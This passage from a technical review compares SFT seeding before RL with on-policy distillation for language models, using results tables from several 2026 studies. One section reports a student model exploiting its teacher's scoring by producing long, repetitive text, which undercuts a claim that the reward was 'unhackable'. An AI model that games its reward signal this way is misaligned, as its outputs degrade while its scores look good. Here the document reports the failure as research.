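Each of these comparisons covers only 10 to 17 seeded models, all tested on mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues compared different SFT losses on logic puzzles, pass@k at large $k$ didn't always preserve the ranking. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so it would be less informative on four-option questions like those in MedQA.

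### How much SFT to use before RL

Several studies found that an intermediate amount of SFT gave the best result after RL. *SPEAR* (Li, Ji et al., 2026) divided the MATH training problems between SFT and RL for Qwen3-4B, varying the split in steps of 10%. The final score was highest when 30% of the problems were used for SFT, and it declined at larger shares.

They attribute the decline to less varied exploration. However, a larger seed set also left fewer problems for RL. Of the 7,500 training problems, the best split used about 2,250 (30%) for SFT and 5,250 for RL, while using 90% for SFT would leave only 750 for RL. Their reward gave partial credit for reasoning that matched the teacher's, so 30% may not be the best SFT share when the RL reward checks only the answer.

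Other studies kept the RL procedure the same and started it from different points in the SFT run. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trained models to find security flaws in code, GRPO did much worse without a seed than with one. But the model that started RL after five passes of SFT scored 9.1% lower than the one that started after three. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained on problems about wireless signals, also got better results starting RL from an intermediate checkpoint than from the last one.

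Too much or too little SFT can also make RL collapse. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30B model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. The runs from 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed, even though the model scored higher on single attempts after 16 passes than after 8. One cause may be that the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes. The paper recommends choosing a starting point by tracking pass@k and response length during SFT.

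### Why the results differ

The effect of a seed depends partly on what the original model can already do in the subject. Two of these studies used the same original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and got opposite results. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, most seeds made little difference to the model's final score or lowered it. On Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, it scored 8.0% with GRPO alone and 49.5% with a seed. The model had probably seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning in pretraining but little that resembled the puzzles, so it had much more to learn from a seed for the puzzles.

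Harder tasks give RL fewer successes to reinforce. OLMo-2-1B could solve some GSM8K problems from the start, which helps explain why eight trivial traces were enough. On Raoof and colleagues' much harder software tasks, Qwen3-8B gained little from RL without a seed from a stronger model. Errors in a weak seed are more likely to matter on such tasks, because a small loss of ability can remove most of the few successes the model has.

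The amount of SFT determines how much the seed data changes the model. A few traces can teach a format with little risk, whether or not their answers are correct. Long training on one kind of solution can leave RL with fewer alternatives to explore, even if every example is correct. This may be one reason Zeng and colleagues' cloned airline and retail agent began RL ahead of the original model but finished no better.

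The length of the RL run also affects the comparison. Misra and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, which gave the models with the worst seeds time to catch up. Zhang and colleagues gave every seeded model the same limited RL training, so a model could finish behind because its seed slowed learning or because its seed lowered the level that RL could eventually reach. Either effect is a disadvantage for a developer with a fixed budget.

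Finally, most of these studies measure recovery on the kind of task that RL rewards. Nothing in RL pushes the model to recover an ability that doesn't affect its reward, such as the instruction following that Yan and colleagues' model lost during its cold start on captions.

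## Teachers that score the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher scores the student's own attempts token by token, instead of writing traces for the student to copy. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, used it to prepare an eight-billion-parameter model for RL. The distillation barely changed the model's accuracy before RL, but after RL the model scored 7 points higher than with RL alone and almost 12 points higher than a copy fine-tuned on the teacher's traces. On-policy distillation can fail badly when teacher and student reason very differently, and one remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's traces first.

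### How the scoring works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token's score is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative scores.

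These scores can show where an attempt went wrong, unlike GRPO's single advantage for the whole attempt. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began this line of reasoning but didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

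This procedure avoids the covariate shift that comes with teacher-written traces, because the teacher gives every score in the context of the student's own text, including its mistakes. The critiques that Zeng and colleagues' expert wrote for the shopping agents had the same advantage.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's is the *KL divergence*, which has two directions. If the teacher gives token $v$ probability $q(v)$ and the student gives it $p(v)$, then

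$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Both are zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the next token in a solution can be algebra, a diagram or a mistake. The teacher gives algebra and the diagram high, roughly equal probabilities. One student puts most of its probability on algebra, while the other spreads its probability too widely.

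| | Teacher | Narrow student | Broad student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Diagram | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Mistake | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | – | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL uses the student's. Forward KL therefore penalises the narrow student for giving the diagram too little probability, and reverse KL penalises the broad student for its frequent mistakes. As a result, training on reverse KL tends to concentrate a student on a few of the continuations that have high probability under the teacher, while forward KL pushes it to cover all of them.

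Averaged over the student's own choices, the token scores in the procedure above equal the negative of the reverse KL. The broad student's score is log(0.01/0.30), or −3.4, when it makes the mistake and +0.36 when it chooses algebra. The average is −0.78, so the reverse KL is 0.78.

When the teacher scores only the tokens that the student samples, a token the student almost never samples will almost never receive a score, even if the teacher gives it high probability. SFT on the teacher's text, which minimises forward KL on average, can teach the student such tokens directly.

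### Accuracy before and after RL

Dong and colleagues compared three starting points for RL: the original model, the model after SFT on verified teacher traces, and the model after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. In the text experiment, the student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was Qwen3-32B. SFT and distillation both used 100,000 mathematics problems, and RL then used the same 17,000 other problems in all three cases. A second experiment used vision-language models of the same sizes. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests for the text models and on 20 varied tests for the vision-language models.

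| Models | Preparation | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 36.48 | 51.90 | +15.42 |
| Text | SFT on teacher traces | 37.75 | 47.48 | +9.73 |
| Text | On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 | +22.16 |
| Vision-language | None | 58.83 | 61.68 | +2.85 |
| Vision-language | SFT on teacher traces | 52.90 | 61.33 | +8.43 |
| Vision-language | On-policy distillation | 60.66 | 63.02 | +2.36 |

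For the text models, nearly all of the benefit of on-policy distillation appeared during RL. On AIME 2024, the distilled model started slightly below the original (24.2% compared with 24.9%) and finished 10 points above it. The distilled model had the highest final score on all eight tests. The SFT model was the most accurate before RL but finished last, so accuracy before RL was a poor basis for choosing a model.

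In the vision-language results, by contrast, distillation raised the starting point but not the later gain. The distilled model started 1.8 points ahead of the original and finished 1.3 points ahead. The SFT model gained the most, largely because it was recovering from a 6-point loss. RL used mainly mathematics problems, while many of the 20 tests covered other subjects, which may have limited the gains.

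Each score seems to come from a single run. RL continued until the logs showed signs of instability, so the runs may have differed in length. If distillation made RL more stable, some of its 7-point advantage in text could come from longer training.

### What distillation changed in the model

One possible explanation is that the distilled model solved more problems before RL, giving RL more successes to reinforce. Dong and colleagues tested this by sampling 64 attempts at each of 1,024 problems from the RL training set. They also compared the text models' token predictions with the teacher's.

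| Before RL | Original | After SFT | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 18.4 | 29.3 | 19.3 |
| Pass@64 (%) | 80.4 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Groups of eight with both successes and failures (%) | 53.5 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Same most likely token as the teacher (%) | 93.58 | 94.25 | 93.82 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the teacher | 0.0170 | 0.0172 | 0.0147 |
| Entropy at reasoning words | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.05 |

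The original and distilled models had almost the same pass@k at every $k$, and GRPO would have found a useful mix of successes and failures about equally often with either. Yet they finished 7 points apart. Pass@64, which worked well for Kang and colleagues' SFT seeds, ranked the SFT model last but did not separate the other two.

The distilled model was closest to the teacher overall, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL calculated here from each model's 20 most likely tokens. The SFT model agreed with the teacher slightly more often on the single most likely token, but it had not learned how the teacher ranked the alternatives.

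The last row measures entropy at words such as "suppose", "therefore" and "however", where a solution can change direction. SFT reduced it by three-quarters, while on-policy distillation slightly raised it. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moves probability towards better continuations while leaving alternatives for RL to explore.

High entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the original model had nearly as much. The SFT model's low average entropy came mainly from its incorrect responses, where entropy was 0.20, compared with 0.82 in its correct ones. Long responses counted for more in the average, so repetitive wrong answers could have pulled it down. In the vision-language models, SFT reduced entropy in both correct and incorrect responses, and the distilled model was again closest to the teacher. These are only correlations across a handful of models.

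### The better objective can change after RL

Dong and colleagues also varied the direction of the KL divergence and whether the teacher or the student wrote the text on which the teacher gave its predictions. All four versions used the vision-language model as the student and the teacher's full probabilities over possible next tokens, so the comparison directly tests whether teacher-written text causes a mismatch.

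| Writer of the text | Objective | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.66 | 63.02 | +2.36 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.17 | 64.87 | +4.70 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.09 | 61.90 | +4.82 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.12 | 59.20 | +3.08 |

Training on the student's own text worked better than training on the teacher's text with both objectives, before and after RL. With forward KL, the difference after RL was 5.7 points, and the model trained on the teacher's text scored lower than the original model trained with RL alone.

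On the student's text, the reverse-KL model scored half a point higher than the forward-KL model before RL, but 1.8 points lower afterwards. Pass@64 before RL did not predict this reversal, since it was 92.68% for both, but the forward-KL model had higher entropy at reasoning words (0.95 compared with 0.63). After RL, the forward-KL model scored higher on 14 of the 20 tests, but two mathematics tests account for almost half of its average lead, and it scored 4 points lower on AIME 2024.

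Forward KL also worked better in *OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. Forward KL reached a peak validation accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 47.0% for the best of four reverse-KL variants. The other three variants broke down within about 60 steps, although Ye and colleagues note that separate tuning might have prevented this.

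### Distillation first, then RL

A developer could also combine the teacher's scores and the verifier's rewards in a single training run. Ye and colleagues compared this with using them one after the other. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 39.85% on seven question-answering tests. The table gives the 3B student's average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Before RL | Final | Gain from RL |
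|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | – | 35.24 | – |
| SFT on the teacher's correct traces, then RL | 32.64 | 41.85 | +9.21 |
| On-policy distillation, then RL | 36.55 | 44.02 | +7.47 |
| On-policy distillation and RL together | – | 36.60 | – |

Combined training did no better than distillation alone. In *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026), which Dong and colleagues cite, Boyan Li and colleagues also favour separate stages. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) offers a possible reason. The teacher's scores push the student in a consistent direction from batch to batch, while RL's pushes vary and partly cancel out, so distillation dominates even when the two are given equal weight.

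On-policy distillation was the better preparation for RL in both experiments, but it helped at different stages. Ye and colleagues' distilled student gained less from RL than the SFT student but finished 2.2 points higher because it started higher. Dong and colleagues' text models had similar scores before RL, but on-policy distillation led to much larger gains from it.

### What the teacher has to offer

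A higher score doesn't guarantee that a teacher will help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for a 1.5B reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. One teacher was the same model after further RL, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other teacher, DeepSeek's 7B model from the same distillation project, scored slightly higher than the 1.5B teacher, but the student learned nothing useful from it.

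Li, Zuo and colleagues then swapped the roles and used the RL-trained 1.5B model as the student. With its earlier version as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from RL. With the 7B teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. They conclude that a teacher needs to have learned something missing from the student's own training, which a larger model trained on the same data may not have done.

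On average, the 7B teacher scored correct attempts above incorrect ones about as reliably as the successful teacher did. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that its scores pushed the student in conflicting directions within each attempt and largely cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

Training the teacher with RL first is one way to give it something new to teach. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a limited set of problems with known answers is better used for RL on the student or on its teacher. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B and the main teacher was Qwen3-8B. "Warm-up" in the table means training with forward KL on the teacher's text.

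| Training of the student | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RL, no teacher | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Original teacher: warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| RL-trained teacher: warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| RL-trained teacher: on-policy distillation only | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| RL-trained teacher: SFT on its traces only | 76.0 | 22.4 |

The original 8B teacher gave worse results than direct RL without a teacher, while the RL-trained 8B teacher gave clearly better ones. The order was the same with Llama models and on programming tasks, although on programming the original teacher was less than a point behind direct RL. An RL-trained 14B teacher did no better than the 8B one.

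Sang and colleagues also tested RL on the student after distillation. They used half of the problems for the teacher's RL and the distillation, and kept the other half for the student's RL. RL on these new problems raised the student's MATH500 score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while RL on the already used problems raised it only to 75.7%. After RL on the new problems, students that had skipped the warm-up or had only SFT scored 77.8% and 77.3%, respectively. With standard errors of nearly a point, the differences between 78.5%, 77.8% and 77.3% are too small to show which preparation was best.

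### When teacher and student reason too differently

On-policy distillation works best when the teacher and student already give high probability to similar tokens. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of tokens that appear in both models' top 16. In a successful run, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed.

They also compared two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had only been pretrained. One teacher was a pretrained model further trained with GRPO, and the other was Qwen3-4B, which had been through Alibaba's full post-training. The GRPO teacher had more overlap with the student at the start and produced a better student. The student trained with Qwen3-4B eventually reached a similar overlap with its teacher but remained less accurate.

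*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pairing of Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and examined what went wrong. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems still rose, but only from 0.2% to 5.4%.

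The cause was visible before training began, when the teacher gave its highest scores to the longest and most repetitive of the student's attempts. This is probably because repeated text is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the teacher assigns a high probability to it appearing again, even though the teacher would rarely start such repetition itself. Thinking Machines had called the teacher's reward "unhackable" because a high score always means that the text is likely under the teacher, but Cui and colleagues' result shows that likely text can still be bad.

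SFT on the teacher's traces before distillation prevented this collapse. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of Qwen3-4B's responses, and it then stayed ahead of the student without SFT throughout distillation. In Cui and colleagues' version, the fine-tuned student averaged 16.4% on four competition tests after distillation, compared with 10.2% for the student without SFT. Some of that lead presumably came from the SFT itself. Ignoring attempts that hit the length limit also helped, raising the average without SFT to 13.2%.

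Teacher-written seed data is still useful, but the amount needed probably depends on how different the teacher and student are. *VOLD* (2026) transferred reasoning from a text model to a vision-language model. Students with too little SFT got no benefit from the teacher's scores, while those with more improved substantially. Dong and colleagues used no SFT before distillation, but their text student already agreed with the teacher on the most likely token about 94% of the time.

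Written traces may also be better for teaching solutions that the student would never find. Cui and colleagues looked for AIME problems that a student could solve only after on-policy distillation, and found none in two otherwise successful runs. They sampled 256 attempts per problem from each model, and up to 1,024 from the original student on problems where it seemed to be behind. Both teachers were RL-trained versions of the student, so a teacher with different knowledge might have added more.

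Long responses are also difficult because the student's text can drift away from anything the teacher would write. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over the student's attempts at different points. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Distillation worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable late in training at 10,000 or more. This is a concern for software agents, whose attempts are often much longer.

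Training a teacher for one skill can also harm the student's other skills. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 50 steps of distillation from a teacher trained with RL to follow instructions cut the student's MATH500 accuracy from 34.3% to 8.8%.

### Repairing the side effects of fine-tuning

The original model, rather than a stronger one, can be the teacher and restore abilities that fine-tuning damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% company documents and 30% chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on IFEval, the test of instruction following, fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using general chat prompts, raised the IFEval score back to 83% and the document score to 41%. The same approach might repair a seeded model before RL, but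 Thinking Machines didn't test that.

### Costs and access

Training on written traces requires only the teacher's text, but on-policy distillation requires the probability the teacher assigns to each of the student's tokens. Open-weight models provide these probabilities, but a service that returns only text does not. The standard method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so Sang and colleagues paired teachers and students only within a model family. Cui and colleagues cite newer methods that work with different vocabularies.

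Scoring a finished attempt takes the teacher much less time than writing an answer token by token, because it can process the whole attempt in one pass. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which improved an 8B model in two ways from a similar starting point of 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

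In an experiment by Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 teacher-written examples. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 times as much computing power if the teacher's examples were already available, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The estimate assumes SFT would have kept raising the score at the same rate up to about two million examples.

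These savings don't count the preparation. By Thinking Machines' figures, writing the first 400,000 traces and training on them took about seven times as much computing power as the distillation that followed. Training the teacher can also take a lot of computing power. Sang and colleagues' full procedure with the 8B teacher used about four times as much as direct RL on the student. Extending direct RL to use the same amount raised the student's MATH500 score only from 75.9% to 76.1%.
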